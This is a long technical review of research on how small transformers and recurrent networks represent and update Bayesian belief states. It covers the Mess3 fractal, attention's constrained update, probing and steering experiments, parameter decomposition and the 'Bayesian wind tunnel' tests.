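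The regression cannot show whether the network computes each belief from the one before or has memorised all 88,572 beliefs, because the experimenter carries out every update. To label the context 0 1, the experimenter starts from the uniform belief, applies the matrix for 0, applies the matrix for 1 and rescales. The experimenter then fits the regression to a table in which each row holds one activation vector and one finished belief. The regression does not use the fact that 0 1 continues 0, and reordering the rows would give the same map.

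### Readers question the picture

Soon after Shai and colleagues published their blog post in April 2024, one commenter advised readers to "dial back" their excitement about the graph. He suspected that the plotting method had turned a smooth set of distributions into a fractal. He said he would change his mind if a plain linear projection of the residual stream produced the fractal without further processing.

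The authors replied that they had done exactly this. They had chosen Mess3 because theory predicted a fractal, which made it a demanding test, and they later added that the projection didn't need a constant offset. The commenter withdrew his objection. Another reader reproduced the result in a notebook. One group got a fractal whose three copies didn't overlap, until the authors supplied the values of $x$ and $\alpha$ that the post had left out.

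The commenter was right that the fractal is not specific to neural networks, since any ideal observer of Mess3 has beliefs in that pattern. The experiment found that the activations represent these beliefs linearly. Some readers thought even this was unsurprising. One, who had long promoted the underlying theory alongside Shai, wrote that for anyone who understood it the result "can't be any other way". But he agreed with another commenter that the linearity was new, and Goldstein's network shows that the representation could have been nonlinear.

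The most important question in the thread was whether the network uses the belief, which activation patching could test. The authors answered that they hadn't tried it but wanted to. Someone else asked whether the network would still perform well with everything except the belief geometry removed, and the authors said that this would also need an experiment. Testing the updating itself would require a third experiment, which would change the belief at one position and check whether the belief at the next position changes correctly.

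### Other networks and stranger beliefs

Another entry to the same hackathon, by Keenan Pepper, found the belief geometry in recurrent networks. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) then compared transformers with three kinds of recurrent network on a wider range of sources in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. These sources go beyond ordinary HMMs by allowing the matrices $T^{(x)}$ to have negative entries, as long as no sequence of tokens has a negative probability. The update formula stays the same. The vector $\eta$ is no longer a list of probabilities of hidden states, but it still determines the probability of every possible future.

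This more general form can be much more compact than an HMM. An HMM would need infinitely many hidden states to generate a source called Bloch Walk, but a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it. Another source, Moon, has a simple three-dimensional description, although no finite HMM or finite quantum system can generate it. The networks were ordinary software trained on ordinary tokens, and "quantum" refers only to the shape of the space in which the beliefs lie.

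In both transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network), the activations matched these compact geometries almost perfectly. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of belief vectors in the networks with the true angles and found an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Networks with random weights fitted poorly. The beliefs of a model that uses only the last three tokens also matched the activations poorly, with an $R^2$ between 0.42 and 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon.

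That comparison shows that the networks' activations weren't arranged as a catalogue of recent three-token strings, but it doesn't rule out finite-window predictors. A network could still compute its answer from the last few tokens and then represent the result in the compact coordinates.

Riechers and colleagues did not test how the networks compute the updates. They write that the networks behave "as if" performing Bayesian updates, and expect how each architecture computes them to affect how it handles unfamiliar data. An LSTM passes a state from one token to the next and a transformer does not, yet both end up with nearly the same arrangement of points. This finding, their most general, is a reason not to infer the mechanism from the geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues accordingly treat the geometry as a target that doesn't depend on the architecture, and ask how attention produces it.

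### Several hidden sources at once

*Transformers learn factored representations* covers sources made of several parts. The researchers ran three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk side by side and merged their five outputs into a single token, so the network received one stream with 432 possible symbols. A belief about the whole system can vary in 242 dimensions, but if the parts are independent, a separate belief about each part is enough, and together these need only ten. After training, eleven dimensions held 95 percent of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The beliefs about different parts also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

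The researchers then added noise by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five parts, so five separate beliefs no longer hold everything needed for the best prediction. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, especially when the noise was strong. A network limited to separate beliefs has nowhere to store the links, so it can't be following the exact Bayesian update. The geometry can therefore rule out exact updating in this case, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. The study didn't trace how the networks get from one belief to the next. It also doesn't separate beliefs from predictions the way random-random-XOR does, because in these sources the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one with the prediction of that part's next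 output.

### From toy sequences to ordinary text

All these sources are artificial. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, the study with eight hidden states mentioned earlier, a language model wrote ordinary-looking text while the experimenter nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The direction moved to a neighbour on a ring about once every twenty tokens. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone. The best probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.49, and its top guess was the true state 58 percent of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the original model was right 76 percent of the time.

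The control network, which scored slightly lower, had learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. The gap disappeared when the experimenter scored only the part of each document before the first switch. Knowing which states are neighbours doesn't help until a switch has happened, so this is as expected if the first network had learned the ring and used it in forming its beliefs. This comparison is better evidence about the update rule than a single good fit, because it connects the represented belief to a particular fact about how the states change. The evidence still comes entirely from probes, and the study includes no intervention or circuit analysis.

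In a language model trained on real text, nobody knows the hidden states, so there are no correct beliefs to use as labels. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives) in such models. The search uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The main danger is what the paper calls a tiling artefact, in which several features can form a convincing simplex just because each covers a different range of some shared property of the context, even if the network isn't weighing up alternatives. The researchers therefore tried the method first on a toy model whose belief geometry they already knew.

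## How a one-layer transformer builds its beliefs

Piotrowski and colleagues studied how a network forms the beliefs that earlier experiments read out of its activations. They used transformers with a single layer, and therefore a single round of attention. They trained a separate network, with one or two attention heads, on each of many settings of Mess3 and ran every context of up to ten tokens through it. They recorded the residual stream after attention and again after the feed-forward layer.

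They plotted these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't use the correct beliefs, so it can't be fitted to them. The plot showed the belief fractal after the feed-forward layer and a fractal with a different shape after attention alone. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, two directions accounted for 89 percent of the variation after attention alone, and three for 99 percent.

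Attention first computes an approximation of the network's beliefs, and the feed-forward layer then transforms it into the correct geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues explain the attention stage in detail.

### Adding evidence instead of multiplying it

The first step of the exact Mess3 update moves the belief towards one third for each state. The transition matrix $T$ leaves the long-run belief $\pi = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ unchanged and multiplies any deviation from it by $\zeta = 1 - 3x$, which is 0.55 here. This factor is an eigenvalue of $T$, a number by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions. After $n$ steps without new evidence, the deviation is $\zeta^n$ times its original size.

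The obstacle is the second step, which weights the belief by the new token and rescales it. Because of the rescaling, a token's effect depends on the belief before the update, and therefore on all earlier tokens. Attention in the first layer can't take that into account, because the vector that an earlier position contributes depends only on what is at that position. Simplex therefore asks what an observer should believe if it can only add up contributions computed separately from each position.

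The answer that Piotrowski and colleagues propose is the constrained update. Start from $\pi$. For each past token, work out what the belief about the present state would be if that token were the only one seen, and take the difference from $\pi$. Then add up the differences:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

Here $z_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. In Mess3, a single 0 moves the belief from the centre to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a shift of $\delta_0 = (0.267, -0.133, -0.133)$. The shifts for 1 and 2 have the same size and point to the other two corners. A token seen $n$ steps ago still counts, but its shift has shrunk by $\zeta^n$, so the sum becomes

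$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,\delta_{z_s}.$$

In the context 0 1, the 0 came one step ago and contributes 0.55 times its shift, or (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). The 1 is the latest token and contributes its full shift, (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). Adding both to the centre gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while the exact belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

Running the constrained update one token at a time shows how it differs from Bayes' rule. Both rules start with the belief after the 0, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and shrink its deviation to get (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The exact rule then multiplies by (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and rescales, while the constrained rule adds the shift for a 1. Because the constrained rule only shrinks and adds, it can be unrolled into a single sum, which attention can compute for all positions at once.

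| Tokens so far | Exact belief | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| 0 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0.412, 0.441, 0.147 | 0.472, 0.464, 0.064 |
| 0 1 1 2 0 | 0.491, 0.237, 0.271 | 0.489, 0.239, 0.272 |
| a long run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

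The approximation is very good for mixed contexts and poor for repetitive ones. In a run of 0s, the tokens provide partly overlapping evidence, but the sum counts each one as if it were the only evidence. The constrained update is a natural way to fit Bayes' rule into attention, but other additive rules are more accurate. For long contexts at this setting, the additive rule with the smallest average squared error gives the newest token slightly less weight and multiplies the weight of older tokens by about 0.47 per step instead of 0.55. After a long run of 0s, it puts 0.807 on S0, close to the exact 0.818.

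The sum isn't always a belief, because its three entries add up to one but can be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues describe it as a distribution over hidden states, but at the setting Shai and colleagues used, $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the context 0 0 already gives (1.289, −0.145, −0.145). For $x$ below 1/3, the sum stays inside the triangle at every context length only if $\alpha$ lies between $1/3 - x$ and $1/3 + 2x$. At $x = 0.15$, that range is 0.18 to 0.63.

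The matrix equation for the shift in the preprint's main text needs a correction. The text defines the shift through $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$, as above, but the equation rescales each row of $T^{(z)}$ separately, which leaves out the information the token gives about the source's previous state. After a single 0, it would give (0.522, 0.239, 0.239). The numbers here follow the correct formula, which is in the preprint's appendix. In Mess3 the error matters little because, by symmetry, it multiplies every shift by the same factor, about 0.71, so the predicted fractal shrinks but keeps its shape.

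### How attention carries out the sum

An attention head adds $\sum_s A_{d,s}\vec{v}_s$ to the residual stream at position $d$. The constrained update is also a sum over positions, in which each term is a number that depends on distance times a direction that depends on the token. Piotrowski and colleagues match the two sums term by term. If one reads the activations in the plane of the belief triangle, every earlier position has to satisfy

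$$A_{d,s}\,\vec{v}_s = \zeta^{\,d-s}\,\delta_{z_s}\qquad (s<d).$$

The attention weights supply the powers of $\zeta$, and the value vectors $\vec{v}_s$ supply the directions. In a trained network, the attention a token receives should therefore be multiplied by 0.55 with each further step, whatever the tokens are. All value vectors for the same token should be parallel and point to that token's corner.

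The lengths of the value vectors must also adjust, because attention weights must sum to one and the powers of 0.55 don't. Suppose position 5 receives a weight of 0.3 from position 6. Its value vector must then be 0.55/0.3, or about 1.83, times as long as the shift it represents. At position 7 the weight has fallen to 0.165, and multiplying it by 0.55/0.3 gives 0.3025, which is $0.55^2$ as required. In general, the more attention a position receives from the next position, the shorter its value vector should be.

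The current token is a special case because its encoding is already in the residual stream when attention begins. The encoding and the head's attention to the current position must together produce the full shift $\delta$, so the encoding must lie along the same line as the value vector, with a length and sign determined by the attention weights.

### How well the predictions held

In the networks trained at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. Attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and fell off with distance $n$ roughly as $0.55^n$. The first position received far more attention from the next position than any later position received from its own successor, and its value vector was correspondingly shorter. The token encodings were parallel to the value vectors.

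One prediction failed for the first two positions, where the encodings lay along the predicted line but pointed the opposite way. The formula allows especially little variation at the start of a sequence, because the first token can attend only to itself and its attention weight there must be one. The predicted encoding therefore points away from the token's corner unless the second position gives the first a weight above 0.55. Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't yet understand the discrepancy.

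The predicted fractal closely matched the activations after attention when $\alpha$ was between 0.2 and 0.6, and differed more from them outside that range. The paper leaves the cause open. At $x = 0.15$, this range is nearly the same as the range in which the constrained sum stays inside the triangle. That may be a coincidence. Comparing the two ranges at other values of $x$, where the second is wider or narrower, would help to settle it. Simplex's summary says the theory works well for these activations, "though not perfectly".

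These successes are not equally strong evidence for the theory. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed that attention fell off as powers of $1 - 3x$ before they assumed that attention carries out the constrained update, so the theory was built partly to explain this decay. The match is still informative, because the best additive rule described above would decay at 0.47 per step, and after five steps the two predictions differ by more than a factor of two. The relation between attention and vector length is a better test because it followed from the assumption. Most of the comparisons are plots of predicted and observed values, without an overall measure of fit.

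### What the feed-forward layer has to repair

Since each Mess3 belief has its own next-token prediction, any error that attention leaves in the belief would carry over to the output, though it can shrink. The blog post *towards understanding the representation of belief state* gives the determinant of the matrix that turns beliefs into next-token probabilities as $(3\alpha-1)^2(1-3x)^2/4$. The matrix multiplies differences between beliefs by the square root of this determinant, which is 0.22 at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. After the tokens 0 1, the constrained update's belief is off by up to 0.044, but its next-token probabilities are all within one percentage point of the correct ones.

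Piotrowski and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer as a continuous warping that stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. They did not work out how the layer's weights produce this warping.

The two formulas show that the feed-forward layer must do more than stretch the triangle. The constrained fractal consists of three copies of itself scaled by 0.55. Copies larger than half size overlap, whereas the three copies in the true fractal meet only at their tips. Contexts with quite different endings can therefore land in almost the same place after attention. For 0 0 0 1 the constrained update gives (0.472, 0.464, 0.064), and for 1 1 1 0 it gives (0.464, 0.472, 0.064). The exact beliefs are (0.412, 0.441, 0.147) and (0.441, 0.412, 0.147). The constrained update gives the wrong state the highest probability in both cases, so the feed-forward layer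 would have to move these two neighbouring points further apart and swap their order.

As contexts grow longer, some of these near misses become exact, so that two contexts with different beliefs share the same point in the triangle. No function of that point could recover both beliefs, so the network must either make some error or use information from outside the plane. In the example, the latest token would be enough to distinguish the two contexts. The third principal component, which holds about a tenth of the variation after attention, could carry such information, but the preprint doesn't identify what it encodes.

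### Why a negative eigenvalue needs two heads

When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the source is more likely to jump to each of the other two states than to stay where it is, and $\zeta$ is negative. At the extreme, $x = 0.5$, the source never stays and $\zeta = -0.5$. Seeing a 0 then makes S0 likely now and therefore unlikely one step later. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the belief after a 0 is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and it becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) one step later, before the next token arrives. After another step, S0 is again slightly more likely than the other states.

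The contribution of each past token thus has to change sign with every step, in the pattern 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125. A single head can scale a contribution but can't reverse its sign, because its attention weights are never negative and each position's value vector is the same for every later position that attends to it.

The sum of two heads' outputs can have the alternating signs. One head's value vectors point towards the tokens' corners, and the other's point away from them. The signs alternate if the first head attends mainly to positions an even number of steps back and the second mainly to positions an odd number of steps back.

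Piotrowski and colleagues found that at $x = 0.5$, networks with one head captured only part of the belief geometry and predicted worse than networks with two heads, which produced the full geometry with opposite value vectors and complementary attention patterns. This is the most convincing result in the study because the theory predicted which sources would require a second head and what each head would do, although an extra head might also help by adding parameters.

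### What the theory implies for rotated Mess3

The same reasoning applies to rotated Mess3, the source from earlier that has the same belief fractal but turns one place round the circle before each step. Piotrowski and colleagues did not study this source, so what follows is an inference from their theory that no published experiment has tested.

The transition matrix of rotated Mess3 is $PT$. Apart from 1, its eigenvalues are $0.55\,e^{\pm 2\pi i/3}$, a pair of complex numbers. Multiplying by such a number shrinks a vector and also turns it, in this case by a third of a circle. A 0 seen just now shifts the belief towards S0. One step later its shift is 0.55 times as large and points to S1, and after two steps it points to S2. For the context 0 0, the constrained update gives

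$$\pi + \delta_0 + 0.55\,\delta_1 = (0.527,\ 0.347,\ 0.127),$$

where the exact belief is (0.513, 0.316, 0.171). In ordinary Mess3, the context 1 0 leads to the same pair of points.

This correspondence holds for all contexts because Mess3 has cyclic symmetry, so the two sources share their constrained fractal as well as their belief fractal. Unlabelled plots of the activations should therefore look the same for both sources at each stage, after attention and after the feed-forward layer.

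These sources would need different attention circuits. In Mess3, one token's contributions to later positions all lie on a single ray from the centre, so one head is enough. With a negative eigenvalue, they lie on both halves of a line, so two heads are needed. In rotated Mess3, they point to all three corners. Because attention weights are non-negative, it takes at least three value vectors to reach every direction in a plane, so a one-layer transformer that carried out the constrained update on this source would need at least three heads. In the simplest arrangement, each head would attend to every third position back, and the value vector for token 0 would point to S0 in one head, S1 in another and S2 in the third.

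A network could avoid the extra heads by recoding the tokens according to their positions, as described earlier. A one-layer network can't do this in its value vectors, because it adds its token and position encodings together, and recoding requires a token's effect to depend on its position. A two-layer network could recode the tokens in its first feed-forward layer and apply the Mess3 circuit in its second attention layer. A one-layer network with fewer than three heads might still learn a cruder approximation. Training one-layer networks with one, two and three heads on both sources would show whether the theory predicts the right number of heads.

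### How far the account extends

The derivation assumes that each token on its own gives information about the hidden state. Random-random-XOR, the source that emits two random bits and then their XOR, violates this assumption. A single bit shifts the belief about the current state, because it might be the first bit of a block. The shift disappears one step later, because the next bit is random whatever the first one was. The constrained update therefore uses only the latest bit and always predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability. The four-layer transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on this source did represent the source's belief geometry, so it must have combined bits in some other way.

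Mess3 also allows every sequence of tokens, while in most languages and codes some sequences never occur. Even for Mess3, the terms in the theory no longer match the weights one by one if the first layer has many heads, because there are many ways to split the sum across the heads.

In a deeper network, the second attention layer reads vectors that already combine several tokens, so each term in its sum can depend on more than one token. In the version published at ICML in 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with several layers and report that the later layers refine the representations that the first layer builds. Mess3 hardly requires the extra depth, since one layer with two heads came close to the best possible predictions at all the settings tested in the preprint's comparison of architectures.

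### Testing by intervention

Piotrowski and colleagues compared a network's weights and activations with a theory, but did not test the theory by intervening on the activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports such an experiment on the original four-layer Mess3 network, and its results give a reason to be cautious about probes.

They fitted linear probes to the activations just before the output, using both ordinary least squares, the method used in most of this research, and ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. They then used each probe to push the activations towards a chosen belief and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those that belief implies.

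The least-squares probe read the beliefs about forty times more accurately than the ridge probe, with a mean squared error of 0.00009 against 0.004. But pushing along its directions barely changed the output, and the error against the implied predictions was 0.21. With the ridge probe the error was 0.002. Emneby and colleagues trace the difference to how the methods weight each direction. The least-squares weight for a direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance:

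$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{var} + \lambda/n}.$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of examples, and the penalty $\lambda$ is zero for least squares. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, even a small covariance with the belief produces a very large weight. The least-squares probe relied on directions with a variance of about $10^{-8}$, compared with about 5 for the ridge probe. More data would not have helped, because the experiment already used every sequence of up to eight tokens.

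They chose the strength of the ridge penalty by how well the probe steered the network, so the probe's success at steering isn't entirely independent evidence. A third method, which searches directly for directions that steer the output correctly, gives the ridge probe some support, because the plane it found was within 29 degrees of the ridge probe's plane and almost perpendicular to the least-squares one.

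The experiment shows that the network uses its encoding of the belief to predict the next token, which readers had asked Shai and colleagues about in 2024. It also shows that an ordinary probe may identify the wrong part of the activations. The principal components that Piotrowski and colleagues plotted are less prone to this problem because they are by definition the directions of greatest variation. But Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the final linear map, so their test doesn't show how the network computed the belief.

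### A complete circuit for a simpler problem

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, intervened earlier in the computation, on a task with a hidden cause that doesn't change. Each example has three tokens in random order. One stands for the cause, either plus or minus. The other two stand for effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability $p$. When the effects come first, the network has to infer the cause from them.

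If $p = 0.8$, one effect makes its own sign four times as likely as the opposite sign. Two effects that agree raise the odds to 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. Each effect therefore shifts the log-odds up or down by $\log 4$.

The 45 trained networks each had two layers and only 4,051 parameters. One of the two attention layers combined information across tokens by roughly averaging those seen so far. As in Mess3, its weights depended on the tokens' positions, not on which tokens they were. The average of two agreeing effects is the same as a single effect, so the output of attention carried the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

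The final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, restored most of the strength. When the network averages two vectors, the parts that identify the tokens partly cancel. The residual stream is therefore smaller after two effects than after one, and dividing by this smaller size makes the evidence larger.

To test whether this circuit performs the inference, Mohammadpour and Franke artificially added evidence just after the attention layer. The predicted probabilities of the cause and of the unseen second effect moved together, as Bayes' rule requires. The circuit also worked, though less accurately, on pairs of effects they had withheld from training, which a lookup table of memorised contexts would not contain. For these pairs, the residual stream shrank only 67 percent as much as for pairs seen in training, and the network underestimated the combined evidence.

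In this circuit, as in the one for Mess3, attention adds up separate contributions and a later nonlinear step corrects the result. The correction is much simpler here because the cause stays the same while the evidence comes in, so log-odds add up exactly and only the overall scale needs correcting. In an HMM, the hidden state can change between tokens, which pulls the probabilities themselves towards their long-run values, and no single rescaling of the sum can correct this.

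### Taking the weights apart

The Mess3 account does not yet explain what the feed-forward layer does, and methods that decompose a network's weights might help. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced what is now called parameter decomposition. It splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. Singular value decomposition works on one layer at a time, but a mechanism may involve several.

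Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried a later version of the method on a two-layer transformer with a known circuit. The network had to find an earlier copy of a marker token and output the token that followed it. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps, with a single component for each operation that determines where to attend. The decomposed network made almost the same predictions as the original, but its first-layer attention pattern was noticeably different, so matching outputs isn't enough to show that a decomposition is faithful to the original network.

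*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test stricter. During training, an adversary looks for combinations of supposedly unused components whose removal would do the most damage, and the decomposition has to withstand their removal. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, many of the attention components this method found extended across several heads. Finding such components would be useful for studying belief updating, since the circuit for a negative eigenvalue exists only in the combination of two heads. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduced the computation required by extracting only the components that a chosen set of inputs uses. It isolated the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7 percent of the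 computation that the full published decomposition needed.

None of these four papers applies parameter decomposition to belief updating. The one-layer Mess3 network would be a good place to start, because Piotrowski and colleagues have already described its value vectors and attention pattern, which a decomposition should recover. If it does, researchers could then apply the method to the feed-forward weights.

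## Small transformers that match the exact Bayesian posterior

In the first of three linked papers from December 2025, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra started from the network's output instead of its weights. They tested whether small networks can give the same probabilities as Bayes' rule on tasks that have an exact answer which the network can't memorise. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels".

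### Tests with a known answer

In their HMM task, each source has five hidden states and five possible tokens. Every training sequence comes from a newly drawn HMM and starts with a header that gives the network the source's probabilities. A network trained on Mess3 can store three fixed update matrices in its weights, but this one has to take its matrices from the header. The researchers compare its output after each token with the exact belief, computed by applying the update rule along the sequence.

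They compare the two by their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. For five states it runs from zero bits, when one state is certain, to 2.32 bits, when all are equally likely. The error is the absolute difference between the two entropies, averaged over many sequences.

Mess3 shows how sensitive this measure is. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the exact belief after 0 0 0 has an entropy of 0.956 bits. A predictor that used only the last two tokens would give the belief for 0 0, with an entropy of 1.100 bits, so its error would be 0.144 bits. But the measure ignores which state is which. The beliefs (0.513, 0.316, 0.171) and (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) both have an entropy of 1.455 bits, so a network that swapped S0 and S1 would have zero error on this measure. Training penalises that kind of mistake, and the third paper reports that the full distributions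 also agree to within 0.05 bits, though this is a much looser match than the entropy figures below.

The second task uses a random bijection, a one-to-one mapping between symbols. The network is given some input–output pairs and predicts the output for a given input. If that input is new, every unused output is equally likely. With 16 symbols and three pairs seen, 13 outputs remain and the entropy is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. The transformer's average error on 2,000 mappings not used in training was 0.003 bits.

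A network can't store all of the about $2\times10^{13}$ mappings of 16 symbols, but two simple rules give the exact Bayesian answer without them: copy the output if the input has appeared before, and otherwise rule out every output already used. A network could follow these rules without representing a distribution over mappings or processing the pairs in order.

### What the length tests exclude

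The transformer for the HMM task had 2.68 million parameters and trained on sequences of 20 tokens. Up to that length, its average error was $7.5\times10^{-5}$ bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 tokens and 0.0288 bits on sequences of 50. A feed-forward network of about the same size, which received the whole context at once, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both 20 and 50 tokens.

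The transformer can't be using a memorised table of contexts, since every sequence came from a new HMM. It is also unlikely to be using a very short window. In Mess3, a two-token window's error after 0 0 0 is nearly two thousand times the transformer's average error on its own task. The results on longer sequences rule out separate circuits, one for each of the first 20 positions, that stop working at position 21.

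Agarwal, Dalal and Misra report that the error grows smoothly, with no jump at token 20, and call this strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm". But the error grows so much that the computation probably depends on position or length. Updating brings different beliefs closer together, so if an observer repeats the same slightly inexact step, old errors fade as new ones arrive and the total levels off. If errors fade about as fast as they do with Mess3, the total would level off well before token 20 and be much the same at token 30. Instead, the error in the 30-token test was more than 160 times the error within the training length, and all of the increase must come from the last ten positions. The network may have received position encodings that were absent from training, for example, or its attention may have spread over too many tokens.

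The transformer also can't be literally recursive, because information moves between positions only as it passes up through the layers. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) used a transformer of nearly the same size with six layers, which is far too few for fifty updates in a row. They cite earlier work showing that transformers tend to learn "shortcuts" that reproduce the behaviour of simple state machines without imitating them step by step.

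Several algorithms could therefore produce these results. The network could multiply the update matrices in pairs, as in the tree construction described earlier. It could add up separate contributions and then correct the sum, as the one-layer Mess3 network appears to do. It could also compute the belief from scratch at each position, using only a window of recent tokens. For Mess3, the bound given earlier means that a window of 20 tokens removes all but 0.02 percent of the initial disagreement between two observers, so this method would be extremely accurate for sequences of any length.

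The researchers trained a second transformer with attention switched off in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 tokens, but rose to 0.555 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. They conclude that attention in the late layers is essential for longer sequences. The experiment also shows that networks can match the posterior in different ways, since two networks can come very close to the exact entropies at the training length and then behave quite differently beyond it.

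*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proves that the output does determine the mechanism under much stronger conditions. The theorem covers a class of transformers built on the sigmoid function. If such a network gives exact posteriors for all inputs, its weights must carry out belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages about probabilities between connected variables. The wind-tunnel transformers are outside this class, and no finite set of tests can establish that a network is exact on all inputs.

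### Why a close match is expected

Training pushes a network towards the Bayesian answer because the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities, which in these tasks are exactly what Bayes' rule gives. Any sufficiently flexible network with enough data and successful training should therefore end up close to the posterior, whatever method it uses to compute it. *Bayes-filtered transformers* (Wei, 2025) makes this point about transformers trained on sequences from randomly sampled tasks. In the ideal limit, such a transformer's predictions match Bayes' rule exactly, although the network "never explicitly represents a posterior".

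The experiments are still informative about what ordinary training achieves in practice, and Dalal and colleagues found a case where it fails. The mapping in their task is either an arbitrary bijection of 16 symbols or a rotation, which adds the same number to every input, modulo 16, and the network has to infer which. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, three input-output pairs that fit a rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 0.995. The entropy of the next prediction is then 0.056 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for an arbitrary bijection.

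With ordinary integers as tokens, the network's average error was 0.12 bits. When the researchers gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence and explained them in a header, the error was 1.28 bits, and a network with 112 times as many parameters also failed. With unfamiliar symbols whose meanings stayed fixed, the error was 0.009 bits. Relabelling doesn't change the Bayesian calculation, so the failure must come from how the network carries it out. The network seems to have trouble combining lookup with arithmetic. A network trained only to look up the symbols in the header was always right, while one that also had to do the arithmetic was right 18.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing.

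Relabelling didn't cause this problem when the task needed no arithmetic. For example, the network could recognise mappings that return every symbol to itself when applied twice, with an error of about 0.01 bits under either kind of label. In the original HMM task, permuting the names of the hidden states left the error unchanged. That test is weaker than it sounds, because if the random HMMs don't favour any particular state, a permuted HMM is just another example of the kind the network trained on.

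### Transformer, Mamba and LSTM

In the first paper, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra also compare several types of network. They divide inference into three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief through a changing hidden state, and retrieving stored information by its content. The bijection and HMM tasks test the first two. In the task for the third, the network reads 64 cue–target pairs and must recall the target for a given cue.

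Mamba, one of the networks, reads tokens in order and carries a state forward, as an LSTM does, but lets each token control how the state changes. The second paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), reports HMM errors of 0.049 bits for a transformer, 0.031 for Mamba and 0.416 for an LSTM. For Mamba and the LSTM, the table uses the five-run averages from the revised first paper.

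| Network | Bijection error (bits) | HMM error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

The transformer's 0.049 bits is about 650 times the $7.5\times10^{-5}$ bits reported earlier for the same kind of task. The paper attributes the gap to the comparison using a smaller transformer, matched in size to the other networks, while the lower figure came from one optimised for the task. But the supposedly smaller model has 2.7 million parameters and the optimised one has 2.68 million, so size can't account for the gap. The difference must lie in the training or other settings, which the paper doesn't specify at that point. These mattered far more than the choice of architecture, since even the LSTM's HMM error is only about 17 times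 Mamba's. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well the settings suited each network.

Riechers and colleagues found nearly perfect belief geometry in LSTMs trained on sources whose hidden states change, so the authors' explanation for the LSTM's failure here, that LSTMs can't carry a belief through changing states, is too broad. The earlier LSTMs learned one fixed source, while these had to apply new matrices in every sequence. The difficulty may lie in using matrices supplied in the context. The authors do limit their explanation to what the LSTM learned under their training protocol.

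### A proposed division of labour

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra propose that the residual stream holds the belief, attention routes the relevant evidence, and the feed-forward layers update the belief. In their account, the first layer sets out the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate those that don't fit, and the last layers make the remaining probabilities more precise.

The evidence for the residual stream comes partly from plots of what attention adds to it in the bijection task. After 100,000 training steps, the low-entropy cases were bunched together. By 150,000 steps they had spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy, and the network's predictions had improved. But for a new input in this task, the entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has been given, so the curve could equally represent that count. Entropy is also a single number, while a belief over five states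 takes four, so entropy alone doesn't show which states the network assigns high probability.

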